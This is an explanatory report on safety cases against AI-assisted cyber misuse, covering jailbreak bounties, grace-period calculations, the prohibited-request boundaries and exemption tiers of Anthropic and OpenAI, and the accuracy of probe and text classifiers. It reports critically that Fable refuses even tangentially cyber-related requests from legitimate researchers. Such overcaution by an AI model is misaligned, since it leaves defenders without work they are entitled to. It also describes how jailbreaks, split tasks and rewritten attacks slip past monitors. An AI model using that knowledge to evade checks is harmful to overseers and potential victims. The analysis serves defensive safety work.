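3. If the estimate shows that the risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

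Under the second policy, the red team does what attackers would do, which may include searching for months, following social media and buying jailbreaks on black markets. Each discovery changes the evasion curve, and the developer puts the new curve into the uplift model to re-estimate harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls the result a continuous signal of risk and suggests that a standing reward for jailbreaks could supply it.

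Some companies already offer bounties for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outside researchers for universal jailbreaks, and one of its stated aims is continuous assessment of the company's safeguards. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned a programme where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5 for review. A company learns from such a bounty that somebody got past its safeguards, but usually not how many hours the winner spent or how many other people tried and gave up. Nobody can draw an evasion curve without those figures. Clymer and colleagues accept a bounty as a form of continuous evaluation only if the developer sets it up to match their procedure. In practice, this would mean asking participants to log their time, including time spent on failed attempts.

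The month in the third policy is the grace period, the time a developer allows itself between noticing a rising risk and reducing it. Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary. They use a simulation to check whether it is short enough, which depends on how quickly harm follows when the safeguards fail.

In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times over the life of the model. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant starts to behave as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. Averaged over many runs, the yearly rate of harm climbs once the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off at a higher level. With the example's settings, the rate takes three months to cross T.

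Attackers still have weeks or months of work to do after the safeguards are gone, and this delay gives the developer time to act. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the one-month grace period is short enough because the delay is three months.

That conclusion holds only if the developer notices the jailbreak fairly soon. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins when it identifies the rising risk. If it finds out after ten weeks and then takes a full month to repair the filters, it will finish too late. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak. It should state this limit in its safety case and include evidence from the continuous testing that it would notice in time.

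Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. A widely shared jailbreak could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would then cross T sooner. The three-month figure depends on invented settings, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

### Why cyber misuse is harder

Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is difficult to make where there are many routes to harm, or where an attacker can do significant harm with few requests. They also leave threats that develop quickly as an open problem. Cyber misuse can have all three features.

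*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, chosen from a much larger set of combinations of attacker, target and method. They included phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. In its threat modelling for Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions. With so many possible routes to serious harm, a developer can hardly claim that its model adds serious risk through only one.

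Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware requests that closely resemble harmless ones. If the red team cannot get help even with these, it probably cannot get help with the rest. This test may be too strict for cyber security filters. The requests that most resemble harmless ones are often requests that the developer has decided to allow, because defenders make them every day. The red team would succeed constantly, and the estimate of risk would be too high to be useful.

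Attackers can also avoid making any request that looks harmful. OpenAI warns that a user can cause harm by combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. It makes more sense to score a red team on finished results, such as a working exploit, than on how many harmful requests it gets answered, because that count would not include these attacks. OpenAI did something similar when it tested whether known jailbreaks would let Astra complete tasks from ExploitBench, and found that none produced a qualifying exploit. Its search for new jailbreaks found some that obtained help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them.

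The uplift model also needs to change. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Murray and colleagues let AI change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. They use "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks and "efficacy uplift" for an increase in the chance of success. "Target uplift" means that attackers can go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm, and no single factor was the main cause across all of them.

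These estimates are rough. Nine human experts judged only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the others. Where both groups judged the same scenario, the humans expected a far larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, so their results describe a model without working safeguards. But assuming a fixed number of attempts is safe only if AI does not change the number of attackers, and nothing in their results supports that.

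The remedy is to use separate values of a and D for the world with the model and the world without it. In the invented example, suppose the red team's evasion curve stays the same but the safeguarded model attracts twice as many people, so that 200 start each year instead of 100. The number of successes rises from 2.5 to 5, and the uplift rises from $15 million to $40 million. If the attackers also choose larger victims, so that each success causes $15 million in damage instead of $10 million, the uplift reaches $65 million and the model no longer meets the threshold.

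### When an attack takes hours

The most serious difficulty is that misuse may happen faster than developers can respond. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only after two weeks of work, and assume that a novice benefits from a fixed number of requests per day. Their argument for daily retraining relies on an expert judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If that is right, someone who finds a jailbreak in the morning can use only a few answers before the next update removes it.

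Evidence from cyber security points to much faster misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, that used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks that seemed innocent. At the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Even at one request per second, the 300 requests in the invented example would take five minutes instead of 30 days, and a daily update would leave time for tens of thousands. An agent's requests are smaller than a novice's questions, so the two are not equivalent, but a limit of three useful answers a day makes no sense for such an attack.

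Stronger models shorten the work further. In OpenAI's expert trials, Astra took 29 hours to take over a version of a browser that experts later realised lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to take over the official release. It produced a working exploit for the core of a hardened operating system in no more than 12 hours. OpenAI gave the model up to 64 helper agents and no human guidance. An attacker from the public would face the safeguards, but may need only a day or two once a universal jailbreak removes them, which would eliminate the three-month delay in the simulation.

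The case also assumes that the red team is more skilled than the attackers. A company can arrange this when the attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The assumption is much harder to support when the attackers are a state-backed group, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes well-resourced attackers.

A grace period cannot work in its original form here. T limits the rate of harm at any given moment, and if attacks take hours, the rate jumps above T almost as soon as the safeguards fail, before any repair could be made. One alternative is to limit the total harm over a year and work out from that limit how long the safeguards can be down.

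Suppose the yearly harm in the invented example stays the same but attacks take hours. While the safeguards work, the harm from uplift is $15 million a year, which is $35 million below T. While they are down, it is $190 million a year, an increase of $175 million a year or about $480,000 a day. At that rate, the developer can tolerate a combined 73 days of failure per year before the total reaches T, counting each failure from the moment an attacker finds the jailbreak until the repair takes effect. If the developer needs ten days to notice and fix each failure, it can tolerate seven a year but not eight.

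This calculation is useful because it makes the developer count the time before anyone notices a failure, and because it shows that halving the response time lets the developer tolerate twice as many failures. However, it relies on averages, so it suits frequent crimes of moderate size, such as ransomware against small companies, but not an exploit that spreads by itself and does billions of dollars of damage in one day. For an attack like that, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent it.

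### An illustrative claim tree for cyber misuse

The following illustrative claim tree, which no developer has adopted, adapts the scheme to cyber misuse. The top claim is that, for a stated model, group of users and set of safeguards, the model's help with cyberattacks adds less than T in expected harm over a year. Four claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
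| Prohibited requests are correctly defined. | Threat models that trace each serious attack to the steps where the model helps most | An attack that caused serious harm using only permitted requests |
| The safeguards detect prohibited requests. | Red-team exercises scored on finished results, and measured recall on realistic traffic | A jailbreak that works across many prohibited tasks |
| The developer notices when the safeguards miss some. | Staged requests, continuous red-teaming, rewards for jailbreaks, and reports from victims | A jailbreak that was in use for longer than the case allows before staff learned of it |
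| The developer corrects failures in time. | Drills and records of past repairs | A repair that took longer than the case allows, or that attackers soon got around |

All four claims have to hold. The definition determines what the other three are about. Detection limits how much harmful help reaches users, while noticing and correcting a failure limit how long it lasts. For attacks that can do catastrophic damage within hours, the argument depends almost entirely on definition and detection.

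A mistake in the definition is easy to overlook because it does not affect the measured detection rate. Suppose that attackers send 1,000 seriously harmful requests in a week and the definition covers 900 of them. A classifier that catches 95% of those stops 855, so 145 get through. The developer would measure a recall of 95%, because its tests contain only requests that fit the definition, but the true figure is 85.5%. A broader definition would cover some of the missing 100 but would also block more legitimate work. Anthropic made this kind of choice for Claude Fable 5, expecting to block penetration testing and similar professional work until it could better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate.

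A request that the classifier misses raises no alarm, so the developer has to learn of it from another source, and each source has its own delay. A staged request can reveal a failure as soon as staff send it, but a bounty hunter may take weeks to find a technique that attackers already use, and a victim's report arrives after the damage. The developer should therefore state the delay it expects from each source. Whenever it discovers that a jailbreak was in use before it knew, it should compare the actual delay with the expected one.

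The time limit for corrections follows from the other numbers. If the developer can tolerate 73 days of failure a year and expects six failures, each can last about 12 days. If detecting a failure usually takes eight days, four remain to repair it. A developer that cannot make repairs that quickly has to reduce the number of failures, detect them sooner or give fewer people access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

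## Which cyber requests are prohibited, and who may be exempted?

The claim tree begins with the definition of prohibited requests because a detector cannot work without one. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as allowed or not. Two members of staff might label the request for a mail-server exploit differently, one marking it harmful because they picture a thief and the other marking it harmless because they picture a hired tester. A classifier that learns from both labels gets no consistent guidance on such requests. Until a written rule settles which label is right, staff cannot tell whether blocking such a request is a mistake, so they cannot calculate recall or a false-positive rate.

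A company's terms of use cannot serve as that rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to look for or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation. It permits security testing on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and under bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI similarly bans dual-use work that has a malicious purpose, is unauthorised or exceeds its authorisation. People can follow such rules because they know whether they have permission, but a classifier's only evidence is the conversation, in which an attacker can claim permission as easily as a tester can.

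Developers therefore set a second boundary for their classifiers, based mainly on the kind of task. Because this boundary differs from the one in the terms of use, a classifier will sometimes block work that the terms allow. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published its boundary for Claude Fable 5 when it redeployed the model in 2026. It divides cyber requests into four categories.

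| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more from it than defenders | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do this work daily, but it could cause great harm | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block for now |
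| Low-risk dual use | It tends to serve defence more than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | It improves security and offers little or no chance for abuse | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The prohibited category includes evading security software and moving data out of a network. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both, but prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

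Penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, belongs in the second category because it imitates an attack. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in this category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers cannot establish identity or authorization, so they block both legitimate and harmful work.

Anthropic's four categories leave out some crimes, such as theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Other classifiers cover some of these activities. If a safety case counts losses from online scams in its total harm, the developer needs separate evidence about those classifiers.

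### A rule that depends on other companies' models

Finding flaws is the hardest activity to classify, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Anthropic accepts the security community's long-standing view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, so the only flaw-finding it blocks is what it calls high-uplift, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It also blocks the automatic generation of exploits, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that repairs it.

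Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. If a model finds it today, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases. (The example comes from Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, but the flaw-finding rule uses the same comparison.)

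The boundary therefore moves whenever a rival releases a better model, and a single rival with strong capabilities and weak safeguards could shift it for everyone. A search that Fable 5 should refuse in June may be acceptable in December, even though Fable 5 has not changed. Anthropic has to keep testing its competitors' models and retraining its classifiers, or the classifiers will block more than the rule requires.

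This makes some sense, because refusing to find a flaw achieves little if an attacker can ask another model. Security leaders made a similar argument in June 2026, after a US export control prompted by a reported jailbreak made Fable 5 unavailable. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they wrote in an open letter that people could get the same capability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7.

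But the comparison can hide a shared responsibility. If three companies' models can all find the same flaw, each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing because attackers would use the other two, yet attacks would fall if all three refused. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a safeguarded model with a world that has no model. A developer that defines prohibited requests with Anthropic's rule and estimates harm with Clymer and colleagues' formula is using two different baselines, and should say so in its safety case.

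The rule is also difficult to apply to a single request. Someone who submits code for review usually does not know how well hidden its worst flaw is, so an input classifier cannot determine this from the request. An output classifier can examine the flaw the model found, but would still have to determine whether other models could have found it.

### OpenAI's two boundaries for Astra

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of GPT-6 Astra can review code for security and write patches, but it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable. OpenAI also uses monitors to restrict large-scale searches for flaws by AI agents and the development of multi-step exploits for users without special access.

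OpenAI thus limits searches for flaws according to their scale, while Anthropic limits them according to how hard the flaw is to find. Scale is easier to measure and does not change when a rival releases a model. But scale is a poor guide to danger, because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones.

Astra applies a stricter boundary to higher-risk accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use help the standard policy allows. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws at scale can count against an account, but a busy security researcher would do the same things. OpenAI's possible responses therefore range from inviting the user to apply for special access to banning the account. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and gives this as a reason for expanding its exemptions.

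An exemption changes what a model will do far more than a new model generation does. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with the Daybreak Blue exemption. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 5% and 90%. On tasks that imitate an attacker, the exemption raised Astra's completion rate from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which fell outside the exemption's purpose.

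### Who can get an exemption?

OpenAI introduced the two tiers of its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber (or Daybreak), in August 2026. The company argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders needed the best models before attackers began using AI at scale. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

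| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
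| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |

The checks become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its registration details. Applicants describe their work and attest to basic account security. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and provide evidence of competence, such as certifications or a testing accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

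OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, verify their identity, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. The key helps protect approved accounts from takeover, which OpenAI includes in its threat model.

Anthropic sometimes refuses applicants for reasons unrelated to their honesty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

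The effect of approval depends on the model. Anthropic's tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so an approved defender switches to another model. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra it does so only if the user's organisation also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red to be switched on. The 92% figure therefore describes a configuration that an ordinary Blue customer could not use at the end of November 2026.

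In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is much shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category. For example, it omits malware development, and Red Team Access covers the development of offensive tools. Fable 5's category evidently describes what is prohibited for the general public, so a safety case has to specify which users its definition of "prohibited" applies to.

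Anthropic's documents also differ on benign uses. Fable 5's list of these includes reverse-engineering malware, or taking it apart to see how it works. Yet according to the October page, the classifiers on Anthropic's generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, and blocked professionals should apply for an exemption. The list and the exemption programme cover different models, which may explain part of the difference, but some defenders still have to prove their identity to do work that Anthropic considers benign.

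### The boundary in four hard cases

A penetration testing firm wants to break into a client's server, and the client has agreed in writing. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows this, but Fable 5 should block it. The firm can apply for Red Team Access, citing evidence such as public credit for a flaw it recently discovered. That approval covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval to offer a managed service, in which clients receive finished results and never use the model themselves.

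Even then, Anthropic knows who the firm is but not whether it has permission to attack this particular server. In-house teams must promise that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. Anthropic already has customers run a command to prove that they administer a cloud account before linking it. In some cases, a similar procedure could provide a stronger check by showing that a tester controls the target or has its owner's cooperation.

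**A student.** Reading about old flaws or studying for a security certificate is benign. Practising an attack on a deliberately vulnerable machine at home is lawful, but requests for help with it look like an attacker's. A student who applies alone can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, neither of which is meant for general attack practice. A university could apply for Red Team Access, but it could add only members of the testing team named in its application. Of the four cases, refusing the student is the easiest to defend, because a beginner can learn from textbooks and published exercises without a frontier model.

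Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, may ask for help checking a patch. Repairing a known flaw is benign, but the surest way to check the repair may be to write an exploit and confirm that it no longer works. An attacker might send the same code and ask similar questions to learn what the patch fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it.

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned this overlap. Willison (2026) relays security expert Katie Moussouris's account that the reported jailbreak amounted to asking the model to repair code. Willison agrees with her that treating this as misuse is absurd, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Their argument shows that a developer cannot completely ban finding flaws while allowing repairs, but it is not a reason to allow exploits as well, because many repairs do not require one.

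A maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an alternative in which security engineers review a model's findings before they reach the maintainers and then help develop patches and tests. The engineers hold the special access, so the maintainers do not need it.

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif discovered two critical flaws in PHP in August through Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to restricted cyber models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the researchers took two weeks to build working exploits from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers.

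Under Fable 5's categories, this would be high-risk work, and a criminal could have done exactly the same. The researchers' exemption gave the maintainers about two months to prepare patches. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI benefits from that account and cannot be certain that no attacker knew earlier, but the case is still good evidence that blocking everyone would have had a drawback.

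The secrecy ended shortly before the patches came out on October 21. Krazit reports that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches arrived. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) describes governments and organisations rushing to install the patches and the US National Security Agency issuing urgent warnings.

The timing exposes a weakness in a rule based on what other models can find. Once the flaws were public, identifying them told an attacker little new, so the rule would have allowed a model to help. But this was also when the most people knew about the flaws and many websites had not yet installed the patches. In those first days, protection depended on Anthropic's separate rule against generating exploits, or on an equivalent elsewhere. That rule would also have stopped a website's staff from using an exploit to test their own server, unless they already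 had an exemption.

### Identity and content as evidence of intent

The content of a request is often weak evidence of the user's intent. OpenAI reports closing accounts that belonged to a Korean-language malware operation. Many of the operators' requests, such as help with browser extensions or with fixing calls to a cryptocurrency service, could equally have come from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had given the group capabilities beyond what was publicly available.

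A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to know who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people, 950 defenders and 50 attackers, ask for an exploit in much the same words. A classifier that reads only the text has to refuse nearly all of them or help nearly all of them. If the company vets them first, and accepts 80% of the defenders but only 2% of the attackers, it helps 760 defenders and one attacker, and turns away 190 defenders and 49 attackers.

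Vetting is much better than either alternative, but an attacker who passes it gets a model that refuses fewer requests. The 2% is also optimistic for a state-backed group, which can set up a real company or take over an approved account. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse after admitting them. Attackers make up a larger share of rejected applicants than of all applicants, but about four in five of those rejected are still defenders, so a company would usually be wrong to treat a failed application as proof of bad intent.

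Knowing a user's identity is most useful for the middle categories, where honest and dishonest people ask for the same things. It adds little for secure coding, because that help is safe to offer to anyone. A request for help extorting a hospital can be refused on its content alone.

Many defenders object that too much of their work now depends on vetting. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes IBM X-Force researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

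OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, alongside the new Daybreak tiers. When OpenAI later restricted Astra, its researcher Fouad Matin defended the decision in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, saying that the capabilities would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses but could also make attackers more effective without safeguards. Anthropic admits that its safeguards may block allowed work even for approved users, and says it is still refining them.

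Another objection concerns who gets the strongest models. In SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Joe Levy of the security company Sophos argues that defenders need the best tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, criticised the open letter in the same article, noting that most defenders would still be unable to use Mythos, Anthropic's stronger cyber model, which was limited to members of the company's Project Glasswing.

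The October tiers partly address this, since even an individual with Defense Access can now use recent Mythos models. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access, the route for offensive testers, in two weeks, but by early December high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer.

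## How do classifiers detect prohibited cyber requests, and how accurate are they?

Vetting covers only the people who apply for an exemption. For everyone else, the developer needs an automatic way to apply its written boundary between allowed and prohibited requests while the model is running. It can use a second language model to classify the text, a much smaller classifier that takes the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input, or both.

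### How a request becomes a decision

Suppose again that someone asks for a working exploit for a mail server. A text classifier receives the request along with a description of what is prohibited, and returns a verdict or a score. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the request. The developer can run the same check on the answer, but then the system must hold the answer back until the check finishes.

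Text classifiers are expensive because judging a cyber request takes a capable model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange could double the cost of a service if the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors. Each check also adds a delay, which an AI agent may face at every step of a long task. However, a classifier that works from written instructions is easy to change. If the developer changes which requests it prohibits because a rival has released a better model, staff can rewrite the instructions and test the classifier again.

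An activation probe avoids most of the expense by reusing calculations that the main model has already made. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. For the token at position t:

sₜ = w · xₜ + b

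pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sₜ))

Here xₜ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The second formula turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes about 0.12. The developer runs labelled examples through the main model, which does not change, and adjusts w and b until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones score low.

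A request has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. It might average them, take the highest one, or keep a running memory of the conversation. In Google DeepMind's tests, the choice of rule determined whether a probe caught nearly all of one kind of attack or almost none.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. However, only developers with access to the model's internal states can use a probe, and each new model needs a new one because activation patterns differ between models. Changing which requests count as prohibited also takes more work than it would with written instructions, because the probe must be retrained on newly labelled examples.

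A two-stage system, or cascade, uses the probe to decide which requests the text classifier should examine. The developer sets two thresholds, for example 0.2 and 0.9. The system allows any request that scores 0.2 or less, blocks any that scores 0.9 or more, and sends the rest to the text classifier, which decides whether to block them. A request for a soup recipe would be allowed immediately, while the mail-server request might score between the thresholds and go to the text classifier. This saves the company money because the more expensive text classifier runs only when the probe's score is inconclusive. But if the probe gives a harmful request a low score, the system allows it without running the text classifier.

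According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested 13 probes and three text classifiers, which were Gemini models given a fixed set of instructions, on requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study covered only user requests, so it did not test whether the probes or classifiers can detect that an answer is becoming harmful.

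The harmless data included ordinary requests from Google products, with personal details removed. Security experts selected and labelled short attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The team also generated conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, and similar ones that never do. It made very long inputs by surrounding coding requests and attacks with whole collections of software. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of several novels.

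No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team also tested on a different kind of data from the data it used to choose thresholds. For ordinary traffic, for example, it chose thresholds using non-coding requests and tested on coding requests. It trained most probes without very long inputs because training on them cost 22 times as much.

The table compares the probe the team selected for further experiments with a text classifier and an older design that averages over all tokens. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest.

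| Test inputs | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long coding inputs | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
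| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long inputs | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed about one in seven short attacks but nearly every attack in a very long input, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A more sophisticated older design, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A developer that tested either probe only on short requests would not have found the problem.

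The selected probe solved this problem without training on long inputs, but it still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over two-fifths of attacks that an AI model had rewritten. Another probe missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

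They also calculated a combined error for each detector, counting false flags on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks because real attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to interrupt ordinary users. On this measure the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The combined error is useful for choosing a product but would be misleading in a safety case, because the probe scored 2.64% despite missing 42% of rewritten attacks.

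A cascade in which the probe sent about 8% of requests on to Flash had a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade at another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

The team also gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with a combined error of 2.53%, about as good as the human design. Google DeepMind says the findings informed the misuse probes it has put into public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from the test sets, and the live system may use different probes, data and thresholds.

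### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

Many cyber tasks now involve agents that take long sequences of actions, where the harm may lie in the model's actions as well as the user's request. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for this setting. They built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI.

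Iris takes the activations from one layer of Beam, condenses them from 5,120 numbers per token to 64, and uses the result to update a running memory of the conversation. It produces a new score at every token, with one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's reasoning, answers and actions. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

The team divided each conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. If a user asks for ransomware and the model refuses, the request is a harmful chunk and the refusal is a harmless one. A probe that learns this difference can flag the request but not the refusal. Probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained misuse but much worse at finding where.

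A language model labelled each chunk by answering a series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. If the answers left the outcome in doubt, the chunk received no label and did not count in the results. The training set contained more than a million labelled chunks, and the test set had 6,282 conversations with about 25,000 harmful and 92,000 harmless chunks. About half of the test conversations came from real deployment, and the rest from automated red-teaming and outside vendors.

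Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds for Iris and their text monitors so that each would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set they had filled with challenging cases. The text monitor best at finding harmful chunks used the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Result at the 5% setting | Iris | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
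| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmful single requests caught, separate benchmark | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged, separate benchmark | 5.73% | 2.93% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The gap between 93.1% and 72.7% is for finding the exact place where harm occurs. Iris leads by 1.5 percentage points when the task is only to detect whether a conversation contains misuse. A company that wants to stop an agent mid-task needs the exact place, but one that reviews accounts afterwards may do nearly as well with the text monitor.

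Even Iris often flagged harmful conversations late. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations in the test, it flagged 1,865 before or during the first harmful chunk and 795 (28%) only afterwards. It never flagged the other 168. A late flag does not always mean that the user had already received help, since the first harmful chunk may have been a request that the model refused. But the share of conversations that Iris eventually flags still overstates how many it could stop at the start.

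The comparison is also uneven because Iris was trained on labels from the same judge that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 received only a description of the policy and had one attempt at each chunk. Some of Iris's lead may come from learning how that judge labels. Iris does less well on the separate benchmark of single requests, which did not use the judge's labels. It caught slightly more harmful requests than Kimi K3, but its false-positive rate was nearly twice as high, and text monitors did better overall at low false-positive rates.

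Leaving out the doubtful chunks probably makes both detectors look better than they are, because those would be the hardest to classify. But some of Iris's apparent false alarms may have been correct. When the team read chunks from harmful conversations that were labelled harmless but flagged by Iris, many seemed harmful.

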